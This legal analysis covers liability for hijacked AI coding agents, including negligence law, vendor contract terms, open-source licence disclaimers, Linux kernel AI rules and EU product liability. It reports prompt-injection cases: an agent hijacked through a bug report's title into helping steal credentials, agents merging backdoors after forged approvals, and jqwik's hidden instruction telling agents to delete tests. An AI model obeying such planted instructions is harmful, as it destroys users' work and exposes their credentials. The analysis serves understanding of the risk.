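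Every defendant will then say that the attacker is the real cause, but an attacker's crime does not always free a negligent party from liability. Robertson notes that many people would hold a mugger responsible rather than someone who was merely negligent. In *Johnston v. Harris* (1972), however, the Supreme Court of Michigan allowed a claim against a negligent landlord to go to a new trial. A young man hiding in the dark, unlocked entrance of a Detroit apartment building had attacked and robbed an elderly tenant, who sued the landlord for failing to provide proper lighting and a lock. The lower courts had decided that this failure was not a legal cause of the robbery, and the Supreme Court disagreed.

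The court relied on three sections of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. Conduct can be negligent under section 302B if it creates an unreasonable risk that someone else will deliberately cause harm, even by committing a crime. Under section 448, a crime normally breaks the chain of causation even if the defendant's negligence gave the criminal an opportunity, unless the defendant realised, or should have realised, that such an opportunity might arise and someone might take it. Under section 449, a crime doesn't prevent liability if its likelihood is one of the hazards that made the conduct negligent. The landlord should have fitted a lock because of the risk of a mugging in a high-crime area.

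The same reasoning applies to prompt injection. Giving an agent broad permissions while it reads strangers' bug reports is careless because one of them might hijack it, so the operator can't treat the hijacking as a surprise. A 1977 decision quoted by Alexi, a legal research company, shows that California courts accept this principle too. A defendant usually needs to foresee only the general kind of harm. Cline might not have expected an attack through its build cache, but it should have known that a hijacked agent could help someone steal credentials.

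A vendor may argue that the operator ignored its warnings, but careless customers are foreseeable, so a court is more likely to divide the loss between them than to excuse the vendor completely. For a maintainer, leaving old tokens active is careless precisely because they could be stolen. Liability does not last indefinitely, and a downstream user who installs a malicious version months after a clear public warning will struggle to blame anyone else for the full loss.

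Justice Brennan, dissenting in *Johnston*, argued that public safety is the government's job and that the decision would burden property owners in dangerous areas who were themselves victims of crime. Volunteers who maintain popular open-source software are in a similar position, because attackers choose them for their software's reach and nobody pays them for extra security. This is a good reason to expect less of volunteers, but not to excuse them for ignoring a simple precaution they knew about.

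English courts are more reluctant to hold one person liable for another's crime. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), intruders set fire to an empty cinema and the fire damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords rejected the neighbours' claim, largely because the owners did not know that people had been breaking in and starting fires. Cline would have less success arguing that it did not know of the danger, because Khan had warned it repeatedly.

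### Losses that negligence may not cover

A claimant who proves all this may still lose because of the economic loss rule, which bars many negligence claims for purely financial harm. English law has a similar rule, which the court applied in *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972) after contractors cut a power cable to a factory. The factory recovered the value of the metal spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but not the profit on other batches it could not make during the power cut.

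Judges worry that without the rule, one mistake could create an almost unlimited number of claims. The worry is realistic for software, since one malicious release can disrupt thousands of businesses. Most of their losses would be staff time, missed sales and the cost of checking machines, which are the losses the rule is most likely to exclude.

Physical damage to other property falls outside the rule, but courts disagree about whether data counts as property. After customers complained that AOL's software had damaged programs and data on their computers, a federal appeals court held in 2003 that the programs and data were not tangible property. That case concerned the wording of an insurance policy, so it doesn't settle the question for negligence.

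Data-breach cases show that a negligence claim can depend heavily on the claimant's relationship with the defendant. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), hackers stole the personal data of about 62,000 employees of a Pennsylvania healthcare company, and criminals used some of it to file false tax returns. The state's Supreme Court let the employees sue for their financial losses because the company's duty to protect the data existed independently of any contract. It also held that the hackers' crime did not defeat the claim at that stage.

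Banks fared worse in *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets*, decided the same year. Hackers had stolen card details from a grocery chain, and the banks had to replace cards and refund customers. A federal appeals court rejected their negligence claims, mainly because the contracts behind the card system already dealt with such losses. A person whose private data leaks from a company that required it has a claim more like the employees'. A business that spends a week removing a bad package has a weaker claim, and it may not have a contract that lets it recover its losses either.

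In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Delta Air Lines, a customer, put its losses at about $500 million. In May 2025, a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue claims including gross negligence and computer trespass, although CrowdStrike had argued that the economic loss rule barred them. The ruling did not decide whether Delta should win, but it suggests that a customer may get further with a claim of extreme carelessness, such as releasing an update without basic tests, than with a claim of an ordinary mistake.

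Some courts also make an exception for a special relationship. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), California's Supreme Court allowed a restaurant to sue a contractor whose delays had kept it from operating normally, even though the contractor's agreement was with the landlord. The contractor knew which business would suffer. Forty years later, the same court rejected claims from businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of people from their homes. The downstream users of a popular package are more like those businesses, because they are numerous and the maintainer doesn't know most of them.

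The rule may therefore protect maintainers better than any argument that they were careful. An operator that writes software for one named client is more exposed to liability, because its position is closer to the contractor's in *J'Aire*. A vendor's own customers have a contract with it, and courts will usually apply that contract's terms to their financial losses, including any cap on damages.

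## What the agent vendor's contract shifts to the customer

An operator that loses money after a hijacking may be able to show that the agent vendor was careless, but vendors' standard terms leave most of the risk of such losses with the customer, who is usually the operator.

### Four suppliers' terms

The terms depend on how the customer buys the agent. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to Claude Code on individual plans and its commercial terms to customers who use an API key or a company plan. Cline's triage workflow ran on an API key, which suggests the commercial terms applied. GitHub (2026) similarly applies its general terms to individuals who use Copilot and a separate set to businesses. According to GitHub's *Customer Terms*, the business terms changed in March 2026 for businesses that buy directly, while those that buy through Microsoft have a Microsoft agreement instead.

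Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are undated, but ConductAtlas, a service that tracks online terms, dates the version it had on file in May 2026 to 17 June 2025. OpenAI's business customers are covered by a services agreement, issued in May 2025, and by the *Service terms* (2026), which OpenAI updated on 13 November. Businesses that use Cursor are covered by the undated *Master Services Agreement* of Anysphere, the company behind it. Cursor has announced that it now belongs to SpaceX, and Anysphere has renamed the product Grok Build. GitHub's general terms took effect on 27 April 2026.

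| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anysphere (Cursor) | GitHub (general terms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must review the agent's work | Customer, who decides where a human should check | Customer | Customer, who also takes all the risk of code that runs automatically | Account owner, who answers for all activity, including by automated accounts |
| Warranties | None about quality | Service will match its documentation | Service will match its documentation, and reasonable efforts to keep out malware | None |
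| Cap on damages | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | $500 for previews, unless another agreement covers them |
| Excluded losses | Indirect losses, including lost profits and data | Indirect losses, including lost profits, with exceptions such as gross negligence | Indirect losses, and any loss of data, revenue or profit | Losses from using the service |
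| Claims by outsiders that the vendor will cover | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only | Depends on the customer's business agreement |
| Third-party content or services | Not responsible for third-party features | Not liable for third-party content, including security failures | No promises about third-party services | Whoever posts content is responsible for any harm it causes |

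The agreements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Anysphere do not mention prompt injection. The closest terms cover third-party content, and OpenAI's is the broadest. GitHub's term is unusual because it also applies to the attacker. Someone who posts a malicious issue has accepted responsibility for the harm, but that promise is made to GitHub and is of little use if nobody can identify the account's owner.

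Vendors also make customers responsible for what the agents do. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for all "Actions", which include manipulating software. The November update to OpenAI's service terms does the same for "dots and related agentic features", and requires the customer to set limits and review actions. It is unclear whether this provision covers Codex, which has its own section dealing only with software licences.

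Cursor's term on automatic execution is the most direct. A customer who enables the feature assumes "all risks", including security vulnerabilities. But under the contract, Anysphere will also label the feature clearly, and the term relies on the customer having chosen to turn it on. A vendor would have more trouble relying on such a term if its agent acted automatically by default. Cursor's terms for individuals have also grown stricter. Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, reports that Cursor added a warning in June 2025 that users bear all the risks of its suggestions.

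An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. Anthropic, OpenAI or Anysphere will generally pay if a copyright owner sues a customer over code the agent wrote, but the customer must cover its own legal costs and any damages if a downstream user sues over a backdoor in that code. GitHub's *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025) extended its indemnity to previews for enterprise customers and removed the usual cap, but it does not mention security harm.

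Most vendors give even less protection for unfinished features. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for beta services to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is lower. OpenAI and Anysphere accept no liability for theirs.

The caps can be far smaller than the loss. A company that pays $30,000 a year for an agent and loses $4 million could recover at most 0.75% of the loss. For individuals, Anthropic's consumer terms and Anysphere's *Terms of Service* set the cap at the greater of six months' payments or $100, so someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $120.

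### Warranties under US law

Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales of goods that almost every US state has adopted, adds promises to a sale even if nobody discussed them. Under the warranty of merchantability, goods from a professional seller must be fit for their ordinary purpose. Under another warranty, if the seller knows the buyer's particular purpose and knows that the buyer is relying on the seller to choose something suitable, the goods must be fit for that purpose too. A customer could argue that a coding agent that follows instructions in strangers' bug reports isn't fit for ordinary use. The vendor would reply that every agent on the market has this weakness to some degree.

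Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code lets sellers disclaim the implied warranties of merchantability and fitness for a particular purpose, so the vendor rarely needs another defense against a claim under either. A written disclaimer of merchantability must use that word and be conspicuous, which is why these contracts put it in capital letters. The phrase "as is" usually disclaims both warranties too.

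A general disclaimer usually can't cancel a seller's specific description of its product once that description is part of the bargain. OpenAI and Anysphere promise that their services will match their documentation, so an error like the one in Anthropic's documentation about GitHub apps could breach that promise. Anthropic makes no such promise, and it would argue that its technical documentation isn't among the documents it lists as the whole agreement.

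Article 2 may not apply to coding agents, since it covers only goods, meaning movable things. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court held that software can be goods and compared a program on a disk to music on a compact disc. Courts disagree more about online software, which customers access without receiving a copy. Coding agents often combine the two, with the harness running on the customer's machine and the model on the vendor's servers. When a contract covers both goods and services, courts usually ask which predominates. Customers are mainly paying for the model, so they should probably be treated as buying a service.

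Contracts for services don't carry a warranty of merchantability. Customers may get an implied promise of reasonable care, but vendors can usually disclaim that too. This makes the dispute over what counts as goods less important.

Article 2 also allows limits on remedies, with two main exceptions. The buyer can turn to other remedies if the agreed one "fails of its essential purpose", for example if a seller promises only repairs and never manages to make them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Anysphere try to avoid this exception by stating that their caps apply even if a remedy fails in this way. A court can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, usually one that is very one-sided and that the customer had no real chance to negotiate. Businesses rarely win this argument when their losses are financial. A lone developer facing a $120 cap has a better chance, but still not a good one.

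### Gross negligence and *Delta v. CrowdStrike*

Many courts refuse to enforce a liability cap if the vendor was grossly negligent, meaning its conduct fell extremely far below reasonable care. New York's highest court took this position in *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), after a fire-alarm company's dispatcher ignored signals from a burning skyscraper. The court applied the rule to clauses that exclude liability and to clauses that limit damages to a nominal sum.

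California law matters most for Anthropic, because Anthropic's commercial terms apply that law to customers outside Europe and its liability cap has no exception for gross negligence. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the California Supreme Court held that a release from liability for future gross negligence is generally unenforceable. That case involved a child who drowned at a summer camp, so Anthropic could argue that courts should be more willing to enforce a cap between two businesses. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the same court held that a business contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury but can limit them for an ordinary breach of contract.

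OpenAI's and Anysphere's liability caps have an exception for gross negligence. But Anysphere separately excludes liability for lost data, revenue and profits, even in cases of gross negligence, so a customer who proved it might not recover its largest losses.

Failing to solve prompt injection is unlikely to count as gross negligence, because nobody knows how to solve it. A customer would have a stronger case against a vendor that ignored repeated warnings about a specific flaw or released a change without basic tests.

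Delta's claim against CrowdStrike over the faulty 2024 update centers on a lack of basic tests. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tried the update on a single computer. CrowdStrike's lawyers say the contract limits Delta's recovery to the "single-digit millions" of dollars, less than 2% of the loss Delta claims. Delta's lawyers replied that the limit does not cover gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let the gross negligence claim proceed in May 2025 because she accepted that the testing allegation could support it.

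That is the latest widely reported ruling on Delta's claims, and anyone relying on the case in late 2026 should check for later orders. The judge had to assume Delta's allegations were true and did not rule on how much Delta could recover. The case is also simpler than a hijacking because CrowdStrike wrote and distributed the faulty update itself, whereas an agent vendor can blame an attacker and the permissions the customer chose.

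### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its planned stock market listing that its liability caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over autonomous agents, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. The prospectus also lists unsettled questions, such as whether an agent's actions count as a product or a service, and when they legally bind whoever deployed it. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) connects the risk to agents that have deep access to customers' systems and can run for days at a time.

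Companies have good reason to list every serious risk in a prospectus, because investors may sue over an omission. The warning is therefore not an admission that the caps are invalid, but both risks it describes are realistic. A court might refuse to enforce a cap, and even enforceable caps could leave Anthropic owing a huge amount. If one flaw harmed every business customer at once, claims up to the cap could total a year's revenue from all of them.

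Insurance may not cover the losses that the contract leaves with the customer. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning in the company's prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. An ordinary hijacking would be much smaller, but one that spread through a popular package could affect many insured companies at once.

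Regulators haven't settled who should pay either. Free Press Journal reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, suggested in September that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct an agent. He also asked whether an innocent user should be responsible for an unforeseen result. The standard terms mostly put the loss from such a result on the customer rather than the vendor.

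### Stricter rules in the UK and the EU

Vendors have less freedom to shift responsibility to customers in Europe, especially when those customers are consumers. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, digital content that a consumer pays for must be of satisfactory quality, and the seller cannot exclude that duty. If digital content damages a consumer's device or other digital content, and reasonable care would have prevented this, the seller must repair the damage or pay compensation. The EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019 includes security among the qualities a consumer can reasonably expect. In both the UK and the EU, unfair standard terms do not bind consumers.

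These rules protect a hobbyist who uses an agent on a personal project, but generally not a freelancer who uses the same agent for work. UK businesses have weaker protection under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which requires a supplier's standard limits on liability to be reasonable. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), faulty software overstated a district's population, so the council set its local tax too low. The Court of Appeal refused to apply the supplier's £100,000 cap, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance.

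A court could criticise a cap of one year's fees for similar reasons, but UK customers may struggle to use the Act against Anthropic. Its commercial terms specify Irish law and arbitration in Dublin for customers in the UK and the European Economic Area. The Act overrides a choice of foreign law mainly when the supplier made that choice to avoid the Act.

The EU has no general equivalent for contracts between businesses, so the rules depend on the country. German courts are among the strictest: they review standard terms even between companies and usually reject a term that excludes liability for gross negligence. EU product liability is separate, and no contract can exclude it.

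### People who never accepted the terms

A downstream user who installs software altered by a hijacked agent usually has no contract with the agent vendor, so the vendor's liability cap, disclaimers and arbitration clause don't limit that user's negligence claim. Anysphere's agreement gives outsiders no contractual rights, but it cannot remove the rights they have under general law.

People who aren't bound by the vendor's contract may still get no compensation. The economic loss rule or other laws may block their claims. In 2025, a federal judge dismissed airline passengers' lawsuit against CrowdStrike because the law that deregulated US airlines overrode their negligence claims. Some states let people other than the buyer rely on a seller's warranties, but this helps little if the seller has validly disclaimed them.

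The vendor may also be able to pass an outsider's claim back to the customer. Under OpenAI's agreement, the customer must indemnify OpenAI against claims related to the customer's content, which includes both what the customer submits and what the model produces. If a hijacked Codex writes a backdoor and a downstream user sues OpenAI, OpenAI could ask the customer to pay. The liability cap would not limit the amount because it does not apply to indemnities.

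Anthropic's contract requires the customer to indemnify it for claims related to the customer's "Inputs", also without a cap. In a case like Cline's, Anthropic could argue that the attacker's issue title was the customer's input. The customer would reply that it never chose those words, and could add that courts in California and Texas generally require clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence.

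## What open-source disclaimers cover and whom they bind

Most people who install open-source software sign nothing and pay nothing, and few open the text file that contains the terms. Almost every such file includes a disclaimer, and a maintainer sued over malicious code would probably rely on it first. The disclaimer protects maintainers less than its wording suggests, although other rules often protect them anyway.

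### Three common licences

The MIT licence provides software "as is", without warranties, and disclaims liability for the authors and copyright holders "in an action of contract, tort or otherwise". This covers negligence, which is a tort, although the clause doesn't name it.

Cline uses the Apache 2.0 licence. Section 7 disclaims warranties and makes users responsible for deciding whether the software suits them. Section 8 excludes liability for damages under any legal theory, "including negligence", except where the law requires it, and gives "deliberate and grossly negligent acts" as examples of such exceptions. Section 9 lets companies that redistribute the software sell support or a warranty with it at their own risk, but they must indemnify the other contributors against any claims that result.

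In version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), section 15 disclaims warranties and section 16 excludes damages unless the law requires them or someone has agreed to them in writing. Under section 17, a court that can't apply these clauses as written should apply the local law closest to "an absolute waiver of all civil liability".

| | MIT | Apache 2.0 | GPL version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Authors and copyright holders | The licensor and everyone whose contributions it has included | Copyright holders and anyone who lawfully modifies or passes on the program |
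| Negligence | Covered by the word "tort" | Covered expressly | Not mentioned |
| Gross negligence and intent | No exception | Exception where the law requires one, with both as examples | Exception where the law requires one |
| Acceptance by people who only run the program | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not required |

The GPL does not mention negligence, which could matter in the United States. In *Gross v. Sweet* (1979), New York's highest court refused to enforce a parachute school's waiver against an injured student because the waiver did not make clear that it covered the school's own negligence. A maintainer could answer that section 17 makes the intention to exclude liability for negligence clear enough.

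When the software is free, the warranty clauses matter less than the liability clauses, because the implied warranties in US law come with a sale and there has been no sale.

### Who has agreed to the disclaimer

Open-source disclaimers are easiest to enforce against a company that copies a library into its own product. Copying code generally requires permission under copyright law, and the company gets that permission from the licence. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US federal appeals court held that a developer who ignores an open-source licence's conditions can infringe copyright. A company that relies on the licence to copy code can hardly reject the disclaimer in that licence if the code turns out to be malicious.

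It is less clear whether a disclaimer binds someone who only runs the program. Under section 9 of GPL version 3, nobody has to accept the licence to receive or run a copy. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), another federal appeals court held that people who had downloaded a free program were not bound by terms they would have seen only by scrolling past the download button. Package managers can install hundreds of components with one command and display no licence. A maintainer would reply that professional developers know these disclaimers are almost universal, which is a fair argument against a software company but a poor one against a hobbyist.

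If a coding agent chose and installed the package, no person may have seen the licence. US rules on electronic agents might still bind the operator to its terms.

The disclaimer does not bind people who never received the software. If a backdoor in a library exposes a shop's customer records, the customers have no agreement with the library's maintainer. They would still have to prove negligence.

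In England, a disclaimer can work without a contract. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), a bank gave a free credit reference "without responsibility", and the House of Lords held that these words defeated a negligence claim by the company that had relied on the reference. Since 1977, a business that relies on such a notice has had to show that the notice is reasonable. This requirement doesn't apply to someone acting outside a business, so a volunteer's disclaimer may be stronger in England than a company's.

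### Gross negligence and intent

Even when the user has accepted a disclaimer, American courts often refuse to enforce it against claims of gross negligence or deliberate harm, as they do with vendors' liability caps. They would probably still enforce the rest of the clause.

Apart from any disclaimer, the US Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields unpaid volunteers for non-profit organisations from liability for ordinary negligence, but not for gross negligence or deliberate harm. It could cover someone who maintains software for a charitable foundation, but probably not someone who publishes a package on their own.

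German law reaches a similar result on different grounds. A Munich court treated the GPL's terms as standard terms when it enforced the licence in 2004, so the strict German rule on gross negligence applies to them. German law also prevents anyone from excluding liability for intent in advance. German courts usually strike out an overbroad clause rather than narrow it, so the MIT licence's liability clause would probably have no effect there.

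The maintainer would then depend on the general law, which favours people who give things away. Under section 521 of the German Civil Code, a donor is liable only for intent and gross negligence. Many German lawyers regard a free software licence as a gift, although the GPL's obligations on people who redistribute code make this less certain. The Federal Court of Justice applied the same standard to tort claims in a 1984 case about free potato pulp that harmed a farmer's cattle. A volunteer sued by a user for ordinary carelessness would therefore have a good defence in Germany even without a disclaimer, but the rule gives less protection against claims by people who never received the software.

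### Whether developers owe users a duty

A maintainer needs a disclaimer only if they would otherwise owe a duty. English judges came close to examining whether such a duty exists in the Court of Appeal case *Tulip v Van der Laan* (2023). Tulip Trading, a company associated with the computer scientist Craig Wright, said it had lost the keys to bitcoin worth about $4 billion, probably to hackers. It argued that the developers of the bitcoin networks controlled the software and had a duty to write a patch to restore its access.

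Tulip mainly claimed that the developers owed it fiduciary duties, which require single-minded loyalty to another person's interests. The developers said they belonged to a large and shifting group that had no such control. The High Court rejected the claim without a trial in 2022. It doubted that owners had entrusted their property to "a fluctuating, and unidentified, body of developers", and noted that a patch that helped Tulip could harm other users.

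The Court of Appeal allowed the claim to go to trial, but did not decide that the developers owed any duty. The argument depended on facts that Tulip had not yet proved, since a sentence quoted in Morgan Lewis' *software developers and fiduciary duties to cryptocurrency owners* (2023) begins "If the decentralised governance of bitcoin really is a myth". White & Case, another law firm, quotes the court's view that the duty might realistically include adding code to move an owner's bitcoin to safety. Tulip dropped the case before trial in April 2024, according to Law360's *Craig Wright’s Tulip Trading discontinues High Court of England and Wales claim* (2024).

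Tulip's case relied on the developers' alleged power over other people's property. The maintainer of an ordinary package controls what goes into the next release but has no such power. Lawyers therefore seem to have exaggerated when they told the New Law Journal (2023) that a win for Tulip would have meant that anyone who had ever contributed open-source code owed duties to all its users.

Some of the High Court's remarks are more relevant to malicious code. The judge thought it "conceivable" that developers would owe some duty if they added a bug that served their own purposes and compromised users' security. She also thought a change that weakened security might give users cause for complaint. But she saw no realistic argument that developers must stay on and keep making updates. These remarks suggest that publishing a harmful release is riskier for a maintainer than abandoning a project.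 They carry limited weight because they did not decide the case and the Court of Appeal overturned the result.

### Exemptions in EU law

No licence can exclude EU product liability, so volunteers need an exemption in the legislation. The new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does asking for personal data in return, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

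The exemption does not cover a paid product that includes the open-source code. Suppose a volunteer publishes an image library, and a company builds it into a photo app that it sells. If a backdoor in the library makes the app defective, the company can be liable for the harm. The volunteer remains exempt because they never placed anything on the market. The company also can't easily recover its loss from the volunteer, since it copied the library under a licence with a disclaimer. The disclaimer and the exemption work well together here because they leave the loss with the business that earned money from the code and could have checked it.

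The Cyber Resilience Act is a separate EU law that sets security requirements for digital products. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. A company that sells the photo app will have to take care that the app's components, including free ones, do not compromise its security. The company must also report any vulnerability it finds in the library to whoever maintains it.

The Act also creates the category of open-source software steward, which is an organisation other than the manufacturer, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a documented cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and report certain exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents. Authorities can order them to correct failures but can't fine them. An individual can't be a steward, and accepting donations without aiming for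 profit doesn't make a volunteer a manufacturer.

### Project rules on agents' contributions

Open-source projects also have their own rules about who is responsible for an agent's work. Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit their code. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* allows only a human to add this line, and requires that person to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. It also bars AI assistants from sending bug reports or fixes themselves.

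A person who signs off on a Linux kernel contribution is responsible for it to the project. The Developer Certificate of Origin, which they sign, concerns copyright and licensing, so signing it does not promise users that the code is secure. The kernel uses version 2 of the GPL, which has a disclaimer much like version 3's. A user harmed by a backdoor could not simply demand payment from the person who signed off. But the signature identifies somebody who was supposed to have read the code, which would help a claimant who alleges negligence.

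Disclosure has worked less well for the kernel. It's FOSS reported in April 2026 that the kernel's rules asked contributors to mark AI-assisted code with an "Assisted-by" tag. In July, Brauner (2026) removed the requirement to identify the model, arguing in a patch that naming it gave software companies free advertising. The next day, Layton (2026) argued on the project's mailing list that the tag was of little use because not everyone followed the rule. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, replied that he wanted to know when someone had used a language model so that he could consider it in his review.

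By October, the evidence supported Layton's position. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), about 10% of the 18,533 commits in a forthcoming version had the tag, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors did not know about the rule and others ignored it. Kroah-Hartman came to support removing the tag, and maintainers agreed to remove it at a meeting in Prague on 8 October. The kernel's documentation no longer includes the tagging rule.

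The headline of Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) slightly overstates the change. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, which the proposal left unchanged, ask contributors to disclose the tools they used and to understand and defend everything they submit. Maintainers may reject contributions from people who can't. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report from the meeting that maintainers still want this information, but in the cover letter that accompanies a contribution instead of the permanent change history. The post complains that nobody will be able to tell easily whether AI-generated code introduced a defect. That is a reasonable concern for investigators, but the disclosure tag was also poor evidence because most AI users omitted it.

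Rules addressed to the agent are weaker still. A December 2025 draft, *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation*, stated that any AI assistant reading it "MUST" follow the kernel's requirements. A hijacked agent may follow someone else's instructions instead, so the safeguard is the human who has to check and sign the work.

Other projects refuse all AI-generated contributions. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned them in 2024 over concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. The Zig programming language also bans them, but for a different reason. Simon Willison, quoted on hidde.blog, explains that reviewing even a perfect AI-written contribution takes the Zig team's time without helping the project gain trustworthy new contributors.

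A ban helps a maintainer show that a contributor broke the rules by secretly submitting an agent's work. But it doesn't make the code safe or excuse the maintainer from reviewing it, and maintainers can't reliably detect violations. The kernel's approach is more useful for assigning responsibility because it requires a named person whether or not anyone admits to using AI.

### Three maintainers

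A volunteer might publish a small package under the MIT licence and let an agent merge proposed changes. If the agent mistakes a forged comment for a trusted colleague's approval, as in Choi and colleagues' tests, it could merge a backdoor. A company that built the package into its own software might then spend a week removing the backdoor.

In the United States, the company would probably recover nothing from the volunteer. It copied the package under the licence, the disclaimer covers negligence, and the economic loss rule may bar the claim anyway. In Germany, the company would have to prove gross negligence. Trusting a popular agent's default settings probably would not be enough, but the company would have a better case if the volunteer had ignored a specific warning for weeks, as Cline did with Khan's report. The volunteer is also exempt from the EU's product liability rules. Someone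 whose files the backdoor destroyed would have a more realistic claim against a business that sold them the affected software.

A company that runs an open-source project as its business has much less protection. Its Apache licence may still exclude liability for ordinary negligence towards other developers who copy the code. But an English court could ask whether the exclusion is reasonable, and a German court may not regard the software as a gift if the company distributes it to attract paying customers. It is also doubtful whether the EU exemption applies. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a company that gives away a program to sell other services through it can be a manufacturer, and the same facts would support treating the software as commercial under the Product Liability Directive. Customers who pay for a service have a separate contract with the company, and its terms may differ from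 the licence.

If an attacker publishes a malicious version using a token stolen from the company, a user could argue that the disclaimer doesn't apply, because the company never released or licensed that version. The company would say the claim still arises from use of its software. The user's argument is stronger when the attacker bypassed the project entirely than when the company's own agent merged the code.

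The third maintainer plants the harmful instructions deliberately. On 25 May 2026, the maintainer of jqwik, a library for testing Java programs, released version 1.10.0 with an instruction telling AI coding agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) reports that the release hid this text from people at a terminal but left it readable to any tool that captured the raw output. An agent that ran a project's tests could therefore read the instruction as part of the results. Snyk stresses that the incident involved no stolen credentials or break-in.

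Users who found the text complained that the documentation did not mention it. According to *Protestware for coding agents* (2026), the maintainer then added a paragraph to the user guide but left the instruction unchanged. The person who first reported the instruction removed jqwik from their project. Snyk describes the next version, 1.10.1, as milder.

Anyone whose agent obeyed the instruction in version 1.10.0 would have a strong argument against a disclaimer. The instruction was to delete tests, and tests that use jqwik still belong to the people who wrote them. If a court found that the maintainer intended the deletion, a disclaimer would be unlikely to help in the United States and could not exclude liability in Germany. The maintainer could argue that the text was a protest and that no agent should obey instructions in test results, but hiding the text from human readers makes it harder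 to argue that it was only a protest.

The paragraph in the user guide improves the maintainer's position against people who installed the library later, especially those who read the paragraph. It does not show that these users agreed to lose their work, and it came too late for the first users. The maintainer could have made the same protest by openly asking people not to use agents with the library, which would not have put anyone's files at risk.

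The EU's exemption for non-commercial software has no exception for sabotage, so a victim would have to rely on ordinary tort law. Most programmers keep earlier versions of their work, so the amount at stake may be small if, for example, the victim can restore the deleted tests in an hour.

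## Product liability for software in the European Union and the United States

A negligence claimant has to show that somebody was careless, and a contract may cap the damages a claimant can recover. Product liability can avoid both problems, at least in the EU, where the claimant need not prove carelessness and no contract or licence can limit the injured person's rights. But legislators and courts developed product liability for goods that hurt people, whereas malicious code mostly costs businesses money.

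### The new EU directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. Lawyers disagreed about whether the old law covered software. The new directive covers software whether the customer runs it on a device, reaches it through the cloud or subscribes to it as a service. It treats software developers, including providers of AI systems, as manufacturers.

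The Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) set this date in May, one day earlier than the original text. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but it is less clear which rules cover coding agents already on sale, because vendors update them constantly. An update brings an old product under the new rules only if it is a "substantial modification". Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, this means a change to the product's performance, purpose or type that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee and that creates or alters a hazard or increases the risk. A bug fix would not qualify, but a new model that lets the agent work unsupervised for a day might.

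Member states have until 9 December to write the Directive into national law, and several will be late. The law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), from less than four months before the deadline, lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, which takes effect on time, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Sweden's bill would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the parliamentary notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament as of 4 December.

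These delays matter to victims because a directive binds states, and an individual generally can't enforce it directly against a company. An Austrian victim would have to ask a court to interpret the old law in line with the Directive as far as possible, or sue Austria for failing to implement it.

### Who can claim, and for which losses

The adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), gives only natural persons the right to compensation. An insurer that has paid a victim can take over the claim, and national law may let someone sue on behalf of a group.

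The Directive covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes damage to the defective product itself, to property used only for work, and to data with any professional use. It therefore covers damage to a laptop used for both client work and personal tasks, but not to a file used for both. According to Januschewsky, the new rules also remove the €500 that claimants previously had to bear themselves for property damage, which makes small claims more worthwhile.

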